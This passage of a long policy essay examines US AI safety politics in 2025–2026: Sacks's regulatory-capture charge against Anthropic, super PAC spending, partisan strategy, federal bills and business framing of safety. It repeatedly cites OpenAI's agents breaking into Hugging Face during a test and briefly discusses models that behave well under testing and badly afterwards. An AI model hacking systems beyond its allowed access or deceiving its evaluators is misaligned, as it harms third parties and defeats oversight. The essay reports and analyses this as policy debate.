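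Sacks thinks separate state laws make this worse. In Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), he says 50 states "running in 50 different directions" would be hardest on small companies. In Paris, Vance had returned to his earlier warning about incumbents. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, a reposted news report, quotes his advice that governments should ask who would benefit from safety regulations when a "massive incumbent" asks for them.

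By August 2026, Sacks was making this argument against a federal plan that he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Supporters compared the proposed body to FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices its brokers. Sacks thought it would actually be a government agency that had to approve models before release, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A month later, he also disputed the independence of the evaluator METR. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and objected to letting such evaluators police Anthropic's competitors.

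The capture argument does not require anyone to lie. A company can sincerely fear a danger and still profit from rules against it, much as bail insurers in Idaho stood to gain from a bill that other people supported out of concern about racial bias. Proof of Clark's sincerity would therefore not refute the argument, and the danger could be real even if Anthropic profits. A rule that burdens rivals more than its sponsor would confirm capture, especially if the sponsor had lobbied for the difference.

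### Size thresholds and money on both sides

The California law that Anthropic endorsed, SB 53, does not fit the charge well. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Amodei says Anthropic supported the exemption to protect startups and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the company was supporting a rule that would apply to itself but not to the small firms Sacks was worried about. New York's RAISE Act also applies to the largest companies, according to The Information.

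The thresholds don't rule out regulatory capture that favors some large companies over others, though. A developer with $600 million in revenue has much the same duties as one with $6 billion. Many AI companies already published safety policies voluntarily, so a legal duty to publish them costs those companies little and falls mainly on covered rivals that had not. Testing this weaker charge would require comparing what each covered company spends on compliance. Sacks's point about 50 different regimes also still applies, because a startup exempt from SB 53 may fall under other states' laws.

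His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for those laws is harder to defend. Illinois regulated AI in hiring in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company had caused the state laws on its own, and noted that it had opposed a similar California bill the year before it backed SB 53.

Large developers also fund both sides of the argument. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. That year Microsoft and Meta pushed for the ban on state laws, and Meta helped to fund the industry's super PACs. If safety rules reliably protected incumbents, Microsoft and Meta would have been working against their own interests. They may dislike the costs, or they may expect the rules to help Anthropic more than themselves, which is close to what Sacks alleges. Either way, the spending is evidence against the idea that "Big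 AI" as a whole wants regulation. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls the claim that safety talk is only a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want to speed AI up, and those people have investments too.

Requiring approval before release would be a more serious threat to competition than SB 53, because a company can't sell its product while it waits for permission. How serious a threat would depend on which companies need approval and how long it takes. Sacks compares the plan to drug and aircraft approval, which he says take years, whereas the American AI Security Act would allow the government at most 60 days.

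In September 2026, Sacks proposed a test of the companies' sincerity. Amodei had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without asking for a suspension of antitrust law or a new approval process. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a sincere company could refuse and want rules that bind everyone if slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. Sacks reasoned the same way about China a day later. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes his warning that if American developers paused, "they will race ahead".

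In the same post, Sacks made a strong business case for safety practices. He said that developers faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that after the Hugging Face breach it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. He objects much less to the practices than to the cause and the regulator its supporters want. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, which the European Union is extending to standalone software from 9 December. Liability is also law, but it mostly applies after the harm, when courts must decide who caused it.

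### Speech, speculation and China

Vance's Paris speech repeated the free-speech objection that Cato raised against federally licensed auditors. Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that he complained about Europe's rules on "taking down content and policing so called misinformation". The objection applies only weakly to SB 53's requirement to publish safety protocols. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In response, Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than those of most major competitors.

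The charge that AI risks are speculative now holds for some risks better than for others. In May 2025, Sacks said there was no evidence to justify the level of alarm. By September 2026, he was citing the Hugging Face breach himself. Developers' trouble controlling their own agents is no longer hypothetical, though the breach doesn't show that human extinction is likely. Sacks still told CBS that the public mood was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had reasons to encourage it before an election.

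On China, Amodei replied that selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres was a much bigger threat to the American lead than one state law for the largest companies. He added that Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. Chip restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them is open to the same suspicion of self-interest as the company's other policies.

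### Catastrophe as advertising and distraction

Critics in AI ethics made their case most forcefully in 2023, after Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and many scientists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay from late that year, collects the critics' responses. Meredith Whittaker described the talk of extinction as a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji said it distracted people from tractable work they could start immediately. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that it "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in *Nature* said it "plays into the tech companies' agenda".

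According to the advertising argument, a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is something investors and customers will pay for. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this argument to poorer countries, saying that rich countries' focus on extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while leaving them "ignorant of actual suffering".

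In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. He concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, and his argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Sacks also distrusts Amodei, but he fears that Amodei will succeed in getting a regulator created, while Karpf fears that Amodei will act as the regulator himself.

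There is little evidence on whether Anthropic's safety warnings are a form of advertising. The company's annual revenue rate rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, so the warnings did not scare customers away. But Clark and Amodei published the boat example in 2016, years before they had a chatbot to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that the AI race could threaten humanity, and Asianet Newsable reports that the safety debate has made the company's share sale more uncertain. The warnings could be both sincere and good publicity, and these facts are not enough to tell the two apart.

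The distraction argument also comes from people inside the industry. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried that speculative predictions would crowd out "proximate challenges". The argument relies on the fact that people and institutions have limited attention, but new attention to extinction could come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about AI's other harms.

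### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening news changes the public's concerns. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

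The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the one result that suggested distraction, people in the second experiment who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

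*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her caution is right, because the participants saw a handful of headlines once, and a rating scale lets people score every risk highly, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Whittaker and Buolamwini were talking about regulation, money and legislative attention, and the experiments measured none of these.

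*Attention on existential risk from AI* examines whether warnings about existential risk have drawn money and attention away from AI's present harms, though its evidence stops in 2023 and its author works in AI governance, closer to the safety camp. Biden's executive order covered present harms as well as catastrophic risk, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford Foundation gave her organisation $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. But three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 concerned subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what foundations would have funded, or what governments would have discussed, if the warnings had never become prominent.

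Critics can also cite SB 53 and the RAISE Act as newer examples, since both concentrate on severe risks from the most capable models. But to show that this focus distracted legislators from other harms, critics would need to find a bill on discrimination or privacy that legislators set aside because they were busy with catastrophic risks.

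## The view that AI safety needs politics, and whether one party or both

People who distrust AI developers can draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants companies to restrain themselves without a new regulator, while others want laws that companies must obey whatever their motives.

The argument for laws starts from the fact that an AI accident can harm people outside the company that caused it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. A developer that doesn't bear all the harm from an accident will probably spend too little on preventing one. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to its rivals. A law that binds every developer removes this disadvantage, but legislators have to vote for it.

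AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes several people who make parts of this case. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to regulate companies like his. Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the attempt to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) to Russian roulette. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, said more powerful models are harder to oversee. Trump has instead encouraged "self-policing".

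The argument for political action is strongest for catastrophes, because no court can make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. If a chatbot misinforms a bank's customers, by contrast, the bank can buy from someone else, so the developer pays for some of the harm in lost business. Liability, which Sacks prefers to a regulator, also works for moderate damage.

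People who agree that AI safety needs politics still disagree about how to win votes. Some want to campaign against the AI industry in elections, which in 2026 mostly meant helping Democrats. Others want to keep the issue from becoming identified with either party.

### Running against the industry

After the November elections, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and said the new Democratic majority had to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant forests to supply paper for all the subpoenas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, also quotes Alex Bores, who said that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in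 June 2026 to counter the industry's committees, took the same lesson from the results.

The strategy relies on politicians' fear of losing. If voters punish candidates who take AI money or block safety bills, the money becomes less useful and the bills easier to pass. A party that adopts the cause also brings volunteers, donors, committee staff and, if it wins the presidency, officials who can act without Congress. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a forum post, argues that a president who took the danger seriously could slow development and force companies to adopt safety measures, and that advocates should therefore pay attention to who wins the nominations.

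Some supporters think the public's anger will have political effects whether or not safety advocates take part. For this reason, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* asks mainstream reformers to work with grassroots activists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

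Campaigners can oppose the AI industry without opposing Republicans. In December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects more Republicans to join those who already want AI to slow down. Bannon and Greene, both on the right, attacked the industry before most Democratic candidates did.

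A bigger difficulty is that angry voters may want something other than AI safety. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, disputes that AI safety gains whenever AI becomes more prominent, and predicts that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Elsewhere he has warned the field against building a movement it can't control. A Senate vote six days after the election gives his prediction some support. Senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that, according to Crowell & Moring, would change federal permits and protect electricity customers from data centre costs. The bill responds to a real complaint about AI but wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

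### Keeping either party from owning the issue

Advocates of a cross-party approach worry that opposition to AI safety could become part of being a Republican. A law that one party passes alone is at risk whenever the other party wins, and they think the danger from AI could last for decades. Some cite gun control, which they say Americans mostly discussed as crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending gun rights. States later passed much stronger laws both for and against gun control.

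People who want both parties to support AI safety point to the ozone layer. Scientists had clear evidence of damage, companies helped find a solution, and a Republican president, Ronald Reagan, supported the treaty that restricted the chemicals responsible. Advocates could copy parts of this by getting Republicans to endorse a proposal before they announce it, briefing both parties on the same test results, and giving conservative and liberal journalists equal access. Developers could also report accidents to a confidential shared database, as pilots do, so that politicians at least start from the same facts.

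The approach also requires advocates to stay out of culture-war disputes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* points out that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing, so each side already has a reason for suspicion. Some advocates recommend neither joining nor attacking AI ethics, because conservatives associate work on bias with the left. This may win votes, as dropping the bias requirement may have done in Idaho, but people who worry about discrimination would have to accept less.

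The case of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, shows both the value and the limits of having Republicans argue for AI safety. His bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It also included a plan to protect children who use chatbots, a subject that already appealed to Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

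Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he openly criticised the AI super PACs and technology oligarchs during the race. His bill had failed even though he was a Republican, but opposing a Republican president on AI did not stop him from winning the primary. One state primary can't show how many people voted for him because of AI.

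Others think these precautions are mostly futile. They think any issue that matters enough to American voters becomes partisan, largely regardless of what AI safety advocates say, because two parties competing for votes need to look different from each other. They would try to keep AI out of campaigns for as long as possible and pass bills while few people are watching. Commentators call this kind of lawmaking "Secret Congress". When neither party campaigns on a subject, members can compromise without giving their opponents a victory.

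AI had already become a prominent election issue by November 2026, so it was late to try to keep AI policy out of public view. Details such as who may audit a developer could still attract little attention. But a lack of public attention also helps a bill's opponents. Fiefia's bill failed after a letter from officials whom Utah legislators had reasons to please, and a more public campaign might have made it harder for the legislators to give way.

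A simpler objection to avoiding partisanship is that support from half the country may be better than mild approval from everyone. That depends on how the law gets made. A majority party can pass a state law alone, but in Washington the other party can usually block a bill.

### The comparison with climate change

*The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the politics of AI to the struggle over climate change, with the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other. Its author, who has campaigned for lower emissions, calls such contests "AT BEST slow going". The comparison worries advocates because climate change used to be less partisan.

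In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. As in the 99–1 vote on state AI laws, senators agreed only on what to reject. In 2008 both presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, supported a limit on emissions with tradable permits. A year later, only eight House Republicans voted for a similar bill, and it never reached a vote in the Senate. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters on whether warming had begun also widened, from modest in 2001 polls to wide by 2010. A common explanation is that voters followed politicians and partisan media, though the recession also made costly policies less attractive.

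Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes. They used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, which takes 60 Senate votes to overcome. In 2025, Republicans cut back many of the law's tax credits in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws. One party was able to act alone, but it took decades, and part of the law lasted three years. AI safety advocates would have more trouble using this route, because the procedure is for taxes and spending, not for rules such as a duty to test models.

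AI differs from climate change in ways that might prevent the same partisan split. Oil and coal companies mostly had a common interest in resisting limits on emissions, whereas AI developers fund both sides. A climate law can change what millions of households pay for fuel, while a testing rule for frontier developers directly affects only a few companies. Oil and coal jobs are concentrated in particular states, many of them Republican, which gave the party's politicians a local reason to defend those industries. By contrast, people who live near a proposed data centre often oppose it, whichever party runs their state.

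An AI accident, such as the Hugging Face breach, can be sudden and have an obvious culprit, while nobody can trace a hot summer to one company. But opponents of AI laws and climate laws give nearly the same warning about China, that the United States would restrain itself while its rival did not. Public beliefs about AI may still be open to change. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit the issue will depend on whom people believe AI helps and hurts.

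These differences make a repeat of the climate split less likely, but they offer little reassurance. In 2008, the Republican presidential nominee supported climate legislation. Fiefia and the Republican sponsors of current AI bills are much less prominent.

### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs made the 2026 elections a test of whether money could decide AI policy. Leading the Future, which attacked Bores in 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major donor. Public First, launched a few months later by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) points out that the company said the money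 could not go towards elections.

Both networks have a Democratic arm and a Republican arm, so neither company's allies were backing only one party. The networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, both support some guardrails, including protection for children online, and pre-emption is among their biggest differences.

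According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) had won, with two races undecided. Together the two groups spent more than $117 million, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figures may include state races or spending that the tracker used for the $79 million total didn't count.

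The success rates are weak evidence of influence. If a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it should expect 38 victories even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A better test would compare each result with what would have happened without the money. Nobody can observe that, but close races provide better evidence of the money's effect than safe ones.

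In those races, the industry's network did badly. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each. But all three were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so their defeats don't show that the money hurt them. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, while the Democrats it backed did better.

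Many of the advertisements gave voters no chance to judge AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a commercial from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called Chris Gober, a House candidate, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but didn't explicitly mention AI. The network spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. An industry paid for the commercial, which appealed to party loyalty. It may have earned the donors some gratitude from Gober, but his victory doesn't mean voters in his district want light regulation.

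Campaign spending does not reliably win a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Donors may still get meetings with such politicians, which can be enough to weaken a bill.

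### Why Bores lost

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores came second even though Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network removed a particular critic without getting a candidate who rejected his cause.

Leading the Future may have mainly wanted to frighten other politicians. Before the vote, Molly White, a researcher who tracks this spending, told NEPM's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates. The legislator who wrote a state safety law did lose, and the network could claim credit. But Axios quotes a sceptic who noticed that the network did not celebrate and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible.

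The threat also hurt the people making it. OpenAI's employees protested after the race, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has an interest in finding some good in his defeat, but the network's later preference for safe seats is consistent with his claim.

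### Whether AI won the election for Democrats

Democrats who ran against the AI industry won in surprising places. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres against Republican incumbents. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Some Republicans also thought AI had mattered. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

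It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the Democratic majorities. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats gained in races where AI was barely an issue. Candidates who criticised data centres also talked about jobs and the cost of living. The ballot measures against data centres were more clearly separated from other issues, and voters approved almost all of them. But opposing a data centre because it is noisy and raises electricity bills does not imply a view on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

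The results are more useful as evidence about politicians. Candidates could oppose the industry and win, even when its super PACs had large sums to spend, and incoming committee leaders believe voters want them to act. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the super PACs on this issue. If he is right, running against the industry has made regulation easier to support, regardless of its effect on the number of seats.

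### The votes a federal law would need

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Democrats can pass bills in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but they could not abolish the veto, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

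Several bills already have sponsors from both parties. They differ a good deal from the ones that progressive Democrats are promoting.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
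| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require developers of the costliest commercial systems to be able to shut them down; fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Allow lawsuits against developers and operators of AI agents over hacking |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Give the National Security Agency access to models before release |
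| CLAIM Act (draft) | Trahan (D) | Make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |

Proposals haven't had to be weak to win sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, includes a power to suspend a model, which goes well beyond the voluntary testing that Trump accepted. But introducing a bill is easy. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance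 to act before the election had essentially gone.

The FRONTIER Act also shows how one-party pressure can upset a cross-party bargain. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which gave companies something in return for federal rules. Trahan's revision would weaken that pre-emption and remove much of the benefit to companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether companies would gain anything from such a bill, since they might still face different rules in every state. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from going further. Democrats have more power to insist on this after the election, but they still need Republicans in the Senate.

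National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come before legislation. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Democrats disagree about whether to license developers, give them bank-style federal charters or rely mainly on liability. National Law Review considers legislation most likely on children's online safety and chip export controls, which some Republicans already support, and suggests adding AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill.

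Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. AP's list of the framework's aims does not include catastrophic risk. Democrats could add safety testing to a bill on those subjects, but they would have to accept some of Trump's priorities and explain the deal to voters who had just heard them attack his allies in the industry.

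A spokesman for Leading the Future has also recommended a "broad coalition", because AI regulation cannot pass without 60 Senate votes. He is right about the votes, but the advice suits his employer, since an industry that wants to block a bill has more opportunities when more people have to agree. Public hostility may persuade the necessary Republicans to negotiate. For the next two years, a campaign against the industry can help produce a federal law only if it leaves some Republicans willing to vote for one.

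State governments don't have this constraint. In November, Democrats took full control of six more states, where they can pass AI laws without Republican votes. Congress could override those laws, but the new Democratic majorities make that less likely.

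## The view that AI safety is a matter of business and engineering

Companies can adopt most safety practices without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A bank that loses money when its loan model fails has a reason to test the model, whichever party controls Congress. Some people who want safer AI think advocates should lead with this argument because it appeals to the people who decide what companies build and buy.

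Executives approve spending when it prevents a larger loss or wins a sale. Engineers work to a specification, such as a maximum error rate, and test whether the system meets it. An executive who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction and an engineer who fears it can agree that an AI agent shouldn't be able to delete a customer's records. Neither has to join a movement or trust anyone's motives. Even David Sacks has told developers that reliability is good business.

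Ganapini and Butalid (2025), in *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity*, say that debates about principles often fail to reach business and technology leaders. They want people in their field to present AI ethics instead as a way to keep operations running, reduce risk and protect a brand. Ganapini is a philosopher, and Butalid co-founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They expect pressure from regulators, markets and the public to make responsible AI a business necessity. One of their examples is Microsoft, which prepared early for rules such as the European Union's AI Act. They say this helped it become a trusted supplier in healthcare and finance.

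Their evidence is thin. They cite a 2024 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 46% of executives linked responsible AI to competitive advantage and 44% to risk management, but executives can say this without paying for any safety practice. Their argument also relies on politics more than the title suggests. Microsoft could gain from complying early with the AI Act only because European legislators had passed it.

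### Safety as ordinary engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the engineering case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to let AI systems make important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. They also predict that people will stay in control mostly because of market forces, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation where market forces are not enough.

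Many of the methods recommended by people who hold this view come from older kinds of engineering. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. Under the principle of "least privilege", the agent can open invoices but not payroll files. A circuit breaker stops the agent if it pays out more than a set amount in an hour. A fail-safe sends any invoice the agent can't read to a person, and a one-day delay lets staff reverse a mistaken payment. Engineers can test each of these controls, and none depends on a theory about the agent's goals.

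Narayanan and Kapoor extend this approach to deception, in which a model behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They regard catastrophe from a misaligned AI as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at some minor task long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

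The Hugging Face breach is a problem for that last argument. The failure came early, during a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it still harmed another company. Early failures do little harm only if the developer contains them. An engineer could fairly answer that containment is also ordinary engineering and that OpenAI's failed, but this doesn't explain why a company with OpenAI's money and expertise hadn't built better containment.

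### The comparison with cybersecurity

People who hold this view often compare AI safety to cybersecurity. Ganapini and Butalid expect AI governance to develop as cybersecurity did. They write that companies often treated security as an afterthought twenty years ago, and that it is now part of their business strategy.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain how that happened. The internet made new attacks possible, including worms, which copy themselves from one computer to the next and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their code automatically, issuing repairs faster and building safer browsers. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some tools for finding flaws worked on a scale no human could match, and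 anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

The comparison also suggests putting most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user plans to advertise shoes or steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training more than on the model's refusal. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

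Cybersecurity shows that thousands of companies can adopt safety practices without first agreeing on a political programme. But for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. Many schools, hospitals and small public agencies still have weak defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan list the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. But if developers don't pay to protect a hospital from AI-assisted attacks, the hospital or the taxpayer must. Kapoor and Narayanan want the US government to pass laws, provide money and coordinate its agencies, and they admit that it is bad at this. Their approach also needs politicians, though mostly for funding rather than for limits on what developers may release.

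### What a company will pay for

The business case doesn't support a safety control that costs a company more than it is expected to save. Suppose a software company's AI system has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious incident, which would cost the company $10 million in repairs and lost customers. A control such as a monitoring team would cut the chance to 2% and cost $400,000 a year. Lowering the chance by three percentage points would save the company an average of $300,000 a year, which is less than the control costs, so the finance director turns it down.

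The incident would also do $15 million of harm to other people. If the company had to pay for that too, an incident would cost it $25 million, the control would save it $750,000 a year, and the finance director would buy the control. The decision would change even though nobody had changed their mind about AI and the control worked no better than before, because the business case covers only the harms that the company pays for.

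The company would break even on the control if an incident cost it about $13.3 million, so it would buy the control if it expected to pay a little over a fifth of the harm to others. The result also depends on the 5% chance of an incident without the control, which may be a guess for a new technology. If the real chance were 0.5% without the control and 0.2% with it, the control would save only $75,000 a year, even with all the harm included.

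The example also shows a limit of framing. If an executive has overlooked a loss that the company would bear, an advocate who points it out in business terms may get the control approved. But if the executive has correctly calculated that the control would cost the company more than it saves, describing it as risk management won't help unless those costs or savings change.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They point out that American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all competed by neglecting safety, while workers and the public suffered the consequences. They say these races ended when regulation made companies pay for their own carelessness.

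They are more optimistic about self-driving cars, where the more careful companies have done better, and believe that safety caused much of the difference. Waymo, known for its caution, leads on safety and overtook Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But the comparison covers only four companies, including Tesla, which is too few to prove that safety was the cause. Cruise also fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence over poor safety.

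### Customers, standards and courts

Customers can give developers a financial reason to be careful by refusing to buy from careless ones. Ganapini and Butalid say that ethical considerations increasingly influence purchasing, which gives careful suppliers an advantage. But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they have most reason to ask about harm to themselves. A bank, for example, will ask whether a model invents figures before it asks whether the model could help a criminal attack a hospital.

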